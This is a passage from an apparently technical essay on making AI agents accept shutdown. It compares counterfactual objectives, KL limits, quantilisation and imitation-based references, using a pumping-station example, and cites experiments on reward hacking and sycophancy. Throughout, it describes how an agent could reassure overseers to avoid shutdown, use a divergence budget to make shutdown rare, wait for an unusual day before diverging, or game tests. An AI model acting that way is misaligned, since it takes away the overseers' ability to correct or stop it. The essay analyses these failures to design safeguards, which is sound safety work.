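The training objective and the non-interference constraint can work together. The objective removes the agent's motive to influence its shutdown, and the constraint, which applies whatever the agent's motive, catches any influence that remains. Unlike the two-sided constraint, the training objective also gives the agent no reason to calm its overseers after an honest warning.

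### Earlier proposals and the problem of real orders

The idea of ignoring one causal channel predates the 2022 paper, and its first worked example was about a shutdown button. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016), an AI system can shut down at once, press its own button and then shut down, make ten paperclips, or destroy the button and make nine. Making ten paperclips causes someone to press the button. If nobody presses the button, the system scores the number of paperclips it made. If somebody does, it scores 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button and then shutting down, and 0 otherwise.

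An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and scores 9. Under Taylor's rule, the system chooses as if its action had no effect on whether someone presses the button. The assumed probability of a press comes from the system's own overall strategy, so the strategy must be the best response to the probability it produces. Here the only solution is to shut down at once half the time and make ten paperclips half the time. Both options score 5 in the modified calculation, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. The system leaves the button alone, but its true score is 0 every time, because the button goes unpressed exactly when the system has shut down and made nothing.

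A fixed reference policy would avoid this awkward balancing. If the reference would have led to a button press with probability 0.24, making ten paperclips scores 7.6 and destroying the button scores 6.84, so the system makes the paperclips and lets people press the button. Some default is hard to avoid, though. The alternative to Taylor's rule in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* also requires an assumed probability distribution over the system's actions.

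It is less clear that a system trained this way will stop once someone presses the button. In a ten-step version of the game, some optimal strategies continue making paperclips after the press, and Taylor could not find a stable rule that prevented this. A commenter raised the related problem of warning signs. Suppose a coin toss that the system can see determines whether someone will later press the button. The system should prepare for a press when the coin predicts one, but it ignores the coin because the toss gives no information about what happens in the imagined world used for scoring. An agent that disregards signs of an approaching shutdown could be dangerous in a process plant that operators must shut down in a set order.

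In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) apply a similar scheme to the program that computes an agent's reward. In their example, the program mistakenly rewards an agent for collecting rocks, while the user wants diamonds and will correct the program if the agent visits. An ordinary agent changes the program so that it earns reward for both. An agent with a counterfactual reward function instead pursues the reward the user would have set if a fixed safe policy had been in control. If the safe policy is to go to the user and wait, the agent predicts that the user would have corrected the program, so it collects diamonds.

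They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent could only be motivated to influence the actual reward program in order to learn more about what the program would have been under the safe policy. Even that motive could be harmful if, for instance, the agent interrogated the user by force. One of the assumptions is that the reward program doesn't directly affect the outside world, but a shutdown decision does, because it stops the pumps. The path-specific objective doesn't need this assumption, so it suits shutdown better.

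Everitt and colleagues also point out that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. This is a serious drawback for shutdown, because people most need a shutdown order to work when the agent does something alarming that the reference would never have done. Nobody would have given that order under the reference policy, so the agent's objective gives it no reason to obey.

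The method of Farquhar and colleagues handles this better because it forecasts *Z* from its current value at each decision, so the forecast includes any order the overseers have already given. Forecasting from the current value also causes the weakness from the barging experiment, where the agent takes advantage of changes that have already happened. Whichever starting point the developers choose, they should separately require the agent to comply with actual orders, as Thornley does in his first condition.

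### Fixed averages and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the more general case of an agent that learns its goal from people while it acts. It calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change. For example, an agent told to pursue the goal that someone will write on a piece of paper in an hour can write its own goal there. If it is told instead to pursue the goal that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, writing on the paper gains it nothing. Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process into an uninfluenceable one by choosing a default policy and using the goal that people would have given under it.

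In one experiment, an agent can ask either of two parents whether to become a banker, which has a reward of 10, or a doctor, which has a reward of 1. Both parents would say "doctor". An ordinary learner treats both careers as equally likely to be right until it hears an answer, so it avoids asking and pursues the banker's larger reward. Its true reward is −0.1. The counterfactual agent, whose default policy is to ask the mother, already knows what she would say and earns 0.9. An agent that avoids giving its overseers a chance to find a fault would be acting much like the ordinary learner.

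Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property, "unriggable", which requires only that the agent can't change the expected result of the learning process. They use a game of chess to show why this isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it scores by losing. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way, so the expected result doesn't change, but the agent will reverse the goal because losing on purpose is much easier. Similarly, an agent can keep within a limit on the overall probability of shutdown while moving shutdowns from days with a fault to days without one.

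They warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for shutdown, because overseers are there to react to things nobody foresaw. A default policy can determine in advance how the agent's score treats the overseers' decisions, but they still need to be free to make new ones.

### Estimating what never happened

To use the policy baseline, someone has to work out how the overseers would have reacted to a policy that wasn't in control. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, for effects that extend beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure the required quantity without further assumptions.

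Suppose the agent at the pumping station runs the pumps hard today. Tomorrow, the wear will affect how much water they deliver, which counts toward the score, and what the overseers think of their condition, which doesn't. To score today's action, we need to combine the water delivered by worn pumps with what the overseers would think if the pumps were unworn. The same pumps can't be both worn and unworn, so trying out either policy won't give us the score.

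A simulator can keep two versions of the pumps and combine them. It then needs an assumption about how chance events in the two versions relate, which is the same difficulty as with shared random seeds. It also needs a model of the overseers that is accurate for a policy they may never have worked with. Beliefs are hard to observe, and Farquhar and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into separate variables.

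An inaccurate forecast of the overseers does not restore the agent's incentive to reassure people, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's action. If the developers put the probability of shutdown under the reference at 0.3 when it is actually 0.4, every report scores 7 instead of 6, so the agent gains nothing by reassuring people. The error can still make other choices worse.

The part of the model that predicts reward can still bring the motive back. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) show this in *Counterfactual control incentives*, using an earlier design by Carey and colleagues in which a system predicts what a user would have done if its choices hadn't changed the user's opinions. In their example, a mobile game picks opponents for new players. Losing to an opponent with a flashy mace makes a player overrate maces, the effect the designers want to ignore, but it also teaches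 the player how to use one. The system never meets a player who has learned to use the mace but still has the original opinion of it, so it can't tell from its data whether opinion or skill leads players to buy maces. If it attributes the purchases to skill, it will keep matching players with opponents who carry the mace, even though its score holds the players' opinion fixed.

Something similar could happen at the pumping station. A cheerful note might reassure the overseers and also lead a maintenance crew to skip an inspection that would have paused the pumps. If these two effects always occur together, a learned model could attribute all the extra pumping to the skipped inspection. The cheerful note would then score well with the overseers' decision held fixed, and the agent would learn to send it.

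The designers of the diagrams replied that removing an incentive does not rule out influence as a side effect, and that they had adopted the name "instrumental control incentive" partly to make that clear. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the person deliberately. This is a good point, because a diagram without a path from the agent to the reward through the overseers describes the intended training objective, and a learned model can fail to follow it.

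A more recent method avoids simulating a reference by not training on later outcomes. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. Using the same analysis of incentives, they prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

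The researchers tested this with a language model that first writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests. The MONA-trained agent earned less of the measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. In a small gridworld, ordinary training led an agent to block a camera so it could score twice, and MONA prevented this too. When the researchers let the estimates depend on actual outcomes, the problem could return, much as it does when a borrowed value depends on the agent's action.

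Applied to shutdown, this would mean a report on Monday earns no credit for keeping the station running on Tuesday. But the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever provides the estimate, for example by making a step look more useful than it is. If that person also decides whether to shut the agent down, a report that wins approval could also make shutdown less likely. Removing that incentive would require approval from someone whose opinion does not reach the overseers, or some other limit on what the agent can learn to write.

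## Keeping the agent's behaviour close to the reference

A developer can limit what an agent learns to write by keeping its reports close to the ones the reference policy would have written. If the agent behaves almost exactly as a scripted controller would, the overseers see almost the same things and should reach almost the same decisions. The developer doesn't have to predict how the overseers will react, which is the hardest part of both the non-interference constraint and the path-specific objective. The developer only needs the probability of each action under the two policies, and language models calculate such probabilities as they run.

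AI companies already do something similar for a different reason. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model is trained to write responses that score well with a learned model of human preferences. Too much of this training produces nonsense that scores well, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. The penalty makes up for errors in the reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that all the leading language models of the time had been trained with such a penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty, while models trained on a reward designed to err on the low side did better without it.

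None of this work tests the methods on shutdown decisions. The pumping station figures below apply the general mathematics to that case.

### What a KL limit guarantees

The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence. If the agent takes action *a* with probability π(*a*) and the reference takes it with probability β(*a*), the divergence is

*D* = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*))

where the sum runs over all possible actions. The unit is the nat. Suppose the reference sends a full account of a fault 60% of the time and a cheerful note 40% of the time, while the agent sends each half the time. The divergence is then 0.02 nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and infinite if the agent ever does something that the reference never does. Cohen and colleagues describe it as the evidence an onlooker could expect to gain, while watching the agent act, that the agent and not the reference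 was in control.

A limit on *D* also limits the change in the overseers' decision, provided that the overseers respond to a given report in the same way whichever policy wrote it. To see why, consider the action and the decision together. Their joint divergence splits in two ways:

*D*(action) + *D*(decision, given the action) = *D*(decision) + *D*(action, given the decision)

The second term on the left is zero, because the overseers respond to the same action in the same way. The last term on the right can't be negative. So the divergence between the actions is at least as large as the divergence between the decisions. With probability of shutdown *r* under the reference and *p* under the agent, this gives

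*D* ≥ *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

If the agent cuts the probability of shutdown from 30% to 3%, the first term is −0.07 and the second is 0.32, so its divergence from the reference must be at least 0.25 nats.

The agent needs no more than this minimum divergence if its actions determine whether it is shut down. For example, the reference might write an alarming report 30% of the time, which always leads to shutdown, and a calm one 70% of the time, which never does. An agent that writes an alarming report 3% of the time diverges from the reference by exactly this minimum.

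Overseers who also rely on other information are harder for the agent to influence. In the earlier example, a cheerful note led to shutdown with probability 0.05 and a full account with probability 0.5. A reference that sends the full account five times in nine, and the cheerful note otherwise, produces an *r* of 0.3. The agent can't get *p* below 0.05, and it reaches 0.05 only by sending the cheerful note every time. Doing so gives a divergence from the reference of 0.81 nats, about four times the minimum of 0.20 that the formula gives for the same change.

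The cost of a change depends heavily on its direction:

| Change in the probability of an event | Minimum divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 100% | 6.9 |
| From 30% to 3% | 0.25 |
| From 30% to 0 | 0.36 |
| From 90% to 0 | 2.3 |
| From 99.9% to 0 | 6.9 |

A KL limit restricts an agent much more when it makes rare events common than when it makes common events rare. This suits the limit's usual purpose, since developers mostly worry about bizarre behaviour that the original model would hardly ever produce. It also suits part of the shutdown problem, because a sensible reference would hardly ever disable its off-switch. But an agent that talks its overseers out of an ordinary shutdown is making a fairly common event rare, which uses little of its KL budget. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent could eliminate shutdown altogether unless the reference would have led to it more than 99.995%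 of the time.

Keeping the divergence *D* to 0.0008 nats or less guarantees the tolerance of 0.02 from the earlier examples, whatever the value of *r*. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result which implies that the gap between *p* and *r* is at most √(*D*/2). The limit applies to the total divergence across all of the agent's behaviour for the whole period. An agent under a limit this tight would be nearly indistinguishable from the reference and could hardly do the job any better.

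These are worst cases, in which the agent uses all of its allowed divergence from the reference policy to influence the overseers. An agent trained with a path-specific objective has no incentive to do that and might use nearly all of it to run the pumps well. A KL limit is more useful as a second safeguard for such an agent than as the only safeguard against an agent that gains from staying on.

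### Totals, averages and penalties

Divergence adds up over time. If a report has 300 words and the agent departs from the reference by an average of 0.001 nats per word, the total is 0.3 nats. That could be enough to cut the probability of shutdown from 30% to just over 1%. A developer who watches the average per word might see nothing unusual.

It also matters whether the limit is a fixed budget or a penalty that the agent can outweigh. With a penalty, the agent maximises its reward minus λ*D*, where λ sets how heavily divergence counts. The best policy then multiplies the reference's probability for each action by a factor proportional to *e* raised to the power of the action's expected reward divided by λ. If a week of pumping is worth 10, a week switched off is worth 0, and λ is 4, the odds of shutdown fall by a factor of about 12. When the agent's reports determine whether it is shut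 down, the probability of shutdown falls from 30% to 3.4%, or to 0.3% if pumping is worth twice as much.

Cohen and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments. Once an agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They instead built a policy whose total divergence from the reference could not exceed a fixed limit. A fixed limit fits better with lexical priority, because a higher reward cannot raise the limit.

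### Quantilisation

Quantilisation puts a separate limit on every event. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser ranks the reference's possible actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction *q*, and chooses among them at random in the same proportions as the reference. It behaves exactly like the reference when *q* = 1, and as *q* approaches zero it picks whichever of the reference's possible actions has the highest expected reward.

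The guarantee holds because the actions the quantiliser keeps made up a share *q* of the reference's behaviour and now make up all of the quantiliser's, so each one's probability grows by a factor of at most 1/*q*. The same bound applies to the probability of anything those actions cause, as long as the rest of the world responds as before. Suppose the reference would disable an alarm on 0.1% of occasions. With *q* = 0.05, the quantiliser disables it on at most 2% of occasions, even if doing so earns the highest reward available.

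An ordinary KL limit is much looser here. The quantiliser's divergence from the reference is ln(1/*q*), or 3.0 nats. An agent constrained only to stay within 3.0 nats of the reference could disable the alarm 53% of the time.

Quantilisation does not limit how far a probability can fall, though. If 30% of the reference's reports lead to shutdown and shutdown earns nothing, all of them may lie outside the best 5%, and the quantiliser will never write one. The guarantee helps only when one applies it to the *failure* to shut down, whose probability also grows by at most 1/*q*:

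1 − *p* ≤ (1 − *r*)/*q*

With *r* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 14, so the inequality rules out nothing. To keep *p* within 0.02 of an *r* of 0.3, *q* must be at least 0.97, so the quantiliser could discard only the worst 3% of the reference's behaviour. But if the reference's overseers would stop the station in 99.9% of serious faults, the quantiliser's overseers will stop it in at least 98% of them at *q* = 0.05. Quantilisation therefore protects shutdown best in emergencies where the reference makes it almost certain, and guarantees little in borderline weeks.

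Taylor's analysis also bounds expected costs. According to MIRI, a quantiliser that samples from the best 10% of actions has an expected cost of at most 10 times the reference's, and one that samples from the best 1% at most 100 times. No other strategy with the same cost bound achieves a higher expected reward. If the reference misleads its overseers a little, the quantiliser may mislead them up to 1/*q* times as much. A quantiliser can therefore increase the influence it inherits from the reference, whereas a comparison of *p* and *r* only carries that influence over.

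The factor also grows with repetition. A quantiliser that makes a fresh choice each day with *q* = 0.5 could, over ten days, make some sequence of actions 1,024 times as likely as it was under the reference. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One remedy is to choose a whole policy at the start, so that the factor applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decision problems with many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

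Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when quantilisation's guarantee is worth having. He splits the agent's true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and an unwritten remainder, which the agent can learn about only from human demonstrations. If the remainder can only subtract from performance, or can add only up to some limit, quantilisation offers the best guarantee. If it can add without limit, pure imitation or pure optimisation offers a better one. Shutdown seems to be a favourable case for quantilisation, because the unwritten effect of misleading the overseers is always a cost.

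Carey's experiments came out less neatly. He used three simulated tasks in which an agent could score well without doing what the designer wanted:

- In a car-and-hills task, the agent earned reward for moving right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of reaching the finish.
- A hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and fell over.
- In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

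Quantilisers beat pure optimisers on true performance in all three tasks. Only the strictest quantiliser (*q* = 0.01) in the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation of human players, and in the car and pinball tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee held only in the pinball task. Carey points out that a real quantiliser may fall short of the guarantee because it has only a sample of demonstrations and approximates the ideal distribution.

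For a single report, the developer can approximate a quantiliser simply by drawing 20 drafts from the reference and sending the one with the highest score. A draft can be sent only if it is among the 20, so its probability of being sent is at most 20 times its probability under the reference. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* likewise suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantiliser. It is less clear how to train a long-running agent to behave like a quantiliser, and a participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called this an open problem.

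### Penalties on where the agent ends up

Many small departures from the reference policy can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show this with a simulated insulin pump for diabetes patients. The pump is meant to protect the patients' health, but the reward measures the cost of treatment. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, so its actions look similar, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

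This doesn't contradict the bound on *D*, which uses the total divergence over the whole run. The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues criticise is a discounted average over steps, which can be small even when the total over a long run is large.

They propose a penalty on the agent's occupancy measure instead, which is how often it takes each action in each state, with later times counting for less. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of the agent's visits to the reference's visits, averaged over the agent's visits, minus one. If the agent reaches some state 20 times as often as the reference does, that state counts as 20 in the chi-squared average but only ln 20, or 3.0, in the KL average.

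The theory concerns a proxy reward, one that only approximates what the designer wants. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations the reference visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))

with both gains measured relative to the reference, in standard deviations. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the agent improves the proxy by 1. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.35. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the agent may have made things worse. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a comparable guarantee.

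They then trained agents on flawed rewards in five environments. The table gives the median true reward for each method at its best penalty strength; higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
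| Insulin pump (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the reference. In the traffic task, where the reward was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. Penalising actions prevented the worst of this but barely improved on the reference in the pandemic and insulin pump tasks. Penalising visited states did better in all four tasks where the two approaches differ. The approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, so the last column of its row shows only the effect of replacing KL with chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, as the pumping station's agent would.

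A penalty on visited states deals with small departures that accumulate, but it penalises making shutdown rarer just as lightly. If the only states that matter are "on" and "off", cutting shutdown from 30% to zero gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.43, while raising an event from 0.1% to certainty gives 999. The theorem could still help if the true reward counts misled overseers as a loss, but that depends on how well pumping correlates with the true reward. If the reference had often glossed over a fault in its most productive weeks, pumping would be a poor proxy for what the developers want, and the guarantee would be weak or wouldn't apply.

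Two years later, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, built on this work by training an agent against the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation. They solve for that reward exactly, which gives

true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the example with a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.44, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.35 to 0.40. Subtracting the squared proxy gain makes the penalty smaller for divergence that improves the proxy than for divergence that doesn't. In the paper's experiments, the new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward.

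Both methods have trouble with states that the reference never visits. The correlation places no limit on the true reward there, so the worst case is unboundedly bad and the penalty should be infinite. In practice, both methods estimate the penalty with a second neural network trained to distinguish the agent's visits from the reference's. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the earlier method still visited such states because this network was trained too little to recognise them. Training the network more reduced those visits significantly. In the pandemic and insulin tasks they found no such states, but they acknowledge that the network may have missed rare ones. Their worst-case scores exclude any run that reached such a state, and they report separately how often this happened.

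The reference has probably never visited a state in which a pumping station's off-switch no longer works. The network would need to detect that state from whatever the station records, and those records might not show an overseer's mistaken belief. Someone also has to choose ρ without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The value they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for the insulin pump, and they say there is currently no principled way to choose it.

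### References that only imitate a trusted policy

All of these guarantees compare the agent with the reference that the developer has. Often the developer would rather use a trusted person as the reference, but has only a model that learned to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that keeping the agent close to the imitator doesn't ensure that the agent stays close to the person. They assume only that the person would avoid the outcomes at issue, not that the person deserves trust in every respect.

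KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality. If two towns are each within 10 miles of a third, they are within 20 miles of each other, but two small KL divergences don't guarantee a small third one. Suppose a trusted operator never disables the alarm, and an imitator trained on a limited number of the operator's shifts gives disabling it a probability of 0.001. The imitator is an excellent model of the operator, whose divergence from it is only about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operator, because the agent sometimes disables the alarm. An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 6.9 nats could disable the alarm every time.

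Cohen and colleagues' main theorem suggests that more data would not solve this problem, even though a better-trained imitator would give the act a lower probability. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour. The imitator gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then updates the weights based on what the person does. The proof has four steps.

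1. Pick an event that has never happened before and that a short program can recognise. For every program the imitator is considering, construct a second program that behaves identically until the event happens and then pursues the agent's reward as well as it can.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code has to describe the event, the reward function and how good a policy to search for, together with a fixed amount of code to run the search. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the original's.
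3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data about the person can favour one over the other, so the ratio between their weights stays the same.
4. When the event happens, the imitator must give at least a share 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour. An agent that switches to that behaviour has a divergence from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per extra bit.

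If Δ were 30 bits, a budget of 21 nats would let the agent pursue its reward almost without restriction from then on. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps running or on how safely the person behaved. More training data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

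An agent can also wait before departing from the imitator. It uses none of its KL allowance while it copies the imitator, so it can save the whole allowance for the first unusual day. At the pumping station, that might be the first time a valve and its backup fail together. The overseers would have good reason to consider a shutdown that day, which is also when the KL limit would restrain the agent least.

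Other measures of distance don't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues also consider a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give the same event. They prove that, under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise the agent's reward, even if the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitation. For a yes-or-no decision such as shutdown, this distance is |*p* − *r*|. A developer who allows a tolerance of 0.02 should therefore expect a capable agent to use all of it in whichever direction increases its reward.

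### The teacher experiment

No real imitator considers every possible program, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model close to the state of the art. They set up a written conversation in which Mixtral wrote a student's lines and the agent wrote a teacher's. The agent earned up to 1 point for each student reply, depending on how positive another program judged the reply to be. The reference was Mixtral writing the teacher's lines, and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

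The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student soon fell silent too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 points. Because empty replies are short, many of them fit into one conversation, and the agents switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. They used much of their budget early on to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agents with 10 nats did not have enough to keep the conversation entirely empty, but they used nearly all of their budget moving towards it.

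Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of conversations. It judged the unmodified base model better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It judged the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3%.

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If that is right, the agents were within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people it imitates. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total budget, the average divergence per token fell, but empty replies were no less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the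 average per token.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator into simple behaviour that the imitated people would rarely show, with only a small penalty for diverging from the reference. It does not test the claim that the best strategies for an agent are generally simple, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and the training were too weak to show the full failure. The result comes from one model, one task and seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. There seems to be no published replication with the much stronger models of 2026. It is still worrying that silence incurs so small a penalty, because in the pumping station example, replacing a full account of the fault with silence cut the probability of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.2.

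A developer could avoid the mismatch by declaring the imitator to be the reference. The KL limit would then apply to the right policy, but the agent could still amplify the small probabilities that the imitator assigns to actions no trusted person would take. Which actions these are depends on what the base model learned from its training text.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. An ordinary imitator averages over every explanation with nonzero probability. The pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in 2022, keeps only the most plausible explanations and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns to it.

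Suppose three explanations of the operator's behaviour remain plausible. Under them, the probability of a full account is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the probability of a cheerful note is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest value for each, 0.6 and 0.2. These add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks a person what to do. If the operator would never disable the alarm under even one plausible explanation, the imitator gives that act a probability of zero, and no agent with a finite budget can do it.

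This fixes the comparison with the trusted person. As long as the true explanation is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so an agent that stays within the divergence limit for the imitator also stays within it for the person. By keeping more explanations, the developers can make the chance that the set ever leaves out the true one as small as they like, but this leads to more requests for help. Under the theory's assumptions, these requests become rare over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

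Nobody knows how to build this imitator. The ideal version is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues had no workable approximation to test. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every explanation that matters. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could keep an agent from performing at the highest level.

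Even a perfect version would only give the guarantees of a KL limit with the trusted operator as the reference. Cutting the probability of shutdown from 30% to 3% would still require a KL divergence of as little as 0.25 nats. The requests for help would also affect the overseers, who would learn from a question about an unfamiliar fault that something is wrong. If the operator would have dealt with the fault without asking, the question could raise *p* above *r*, which the one-sided constraint would allow but the two-sided constraint would forbid.

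## The influence that each kind of reference brings with it

The earlier figures for inherited influence at the pumping station were only illustrations. No published experiment seems to have given overseers reports from each kind of reference and counted how often they ordered shutdown. But researchers have measured some of what such an experiment would involve: how readily language models tell people what they want to hear, what models do when someone is about to switch them off, and how far a conversation with a model can change a person's mind.

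### Base models and flattery

A base model writes a status report by predicting how such a report would continue. People write reassuring reports, flatter their superiors and plead for their jobs, so a base model can do the same. Flattery is the best studied of these behaviors. Researchers call a model "sycophantic" if it tends to affirm whatever the user believes, even when the user is wrong.

Sycophancy pushes overseers in whichever direction they already lean. If the chief engineer at the pumping station writes "I assume the valve is fine", a sycophantic system agrees in its report, which makes shutdown less likely. If the engineer writes "I'm worried about the valve", the system agrees with that too, and shutdown becomes more likely. Over a year the inherited influence could average out near zero, even though the overseers never got an independent opinion.

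Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each stage of their training. They used three tests:

- The first counts how often a model drops a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user argues back.
- The second comes from a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues (a different Perez from the one who wrote *The Law of Stop*). A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports.
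- The third scores personal advice for excessive validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's assumptions.

| Test | Base models | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues | 59.0–78.4% | 42.6–67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.4–72.1% | 91.7–93.5% |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal advice | 41.2–52.9% | 74.0–86.8% |

A model that ignored the user should agree with them on about half of the opinion questions, so the base models were already sycophantic, and the finished models were considerably more so. If an agent behaves like these finished models and its reference is the base model, the reference will echo opinions less than the agent does, and the comparison could catch some of the flattery that later training added.

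Most of that increase came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, rather than from the later training on human preferences that people usually blame. After fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. A developer who wants a fairly neutral reference therefore gains little by picking a checkpoint between those two stages.

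The first row of the table goes the other way, with base models giving in more often. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) help explain this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions and measured how firmly each model held its answer by how far its preferred option was ahead of the runner-up. Later training made this lead two to twenty times larger. A base model may change its answer more often simply because it was less sure to begin with.

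The kind of pressure also matters. When the user said that the answer seemed wrong but gave no reason or alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers. They abandoned 20% or fewer in nearly every group of questions, while the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly. Yang and colleagues' users, by contrast, offered arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues found that every base model treats a claim in its prompt as evidence and gives a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. This deference to informed-sounding claims is probably why a base model gives way to an argument.

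At the pumping station, an overseer's grumbling would probably not make a base model change its report. But if the chief engineer has written in the maintenance log that the valve is sound, the base model is likely to repeat that claim. If an agent judged against that model repeats it too, the constraint will not count this as interference.

### One base model is not like another

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints. They gave each model a short moral story, wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. The score is how much more often the model reversed its verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. One family, OLMo-3 7B, scored 0.24 at the end of its first stage of training and 0.59 within 2,000 steps of a second stage, for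 which the developers had added instruction-style text to the training data. The finished base model scored 0.54, compared with 0.10 for the base model of another family, Apertus.

Both are base models in the usual sense, but one gives in to disagreement about five times as much as the other. A developer who says only that the reference will be "a base model" leaves much of the reference's influence unspecified.

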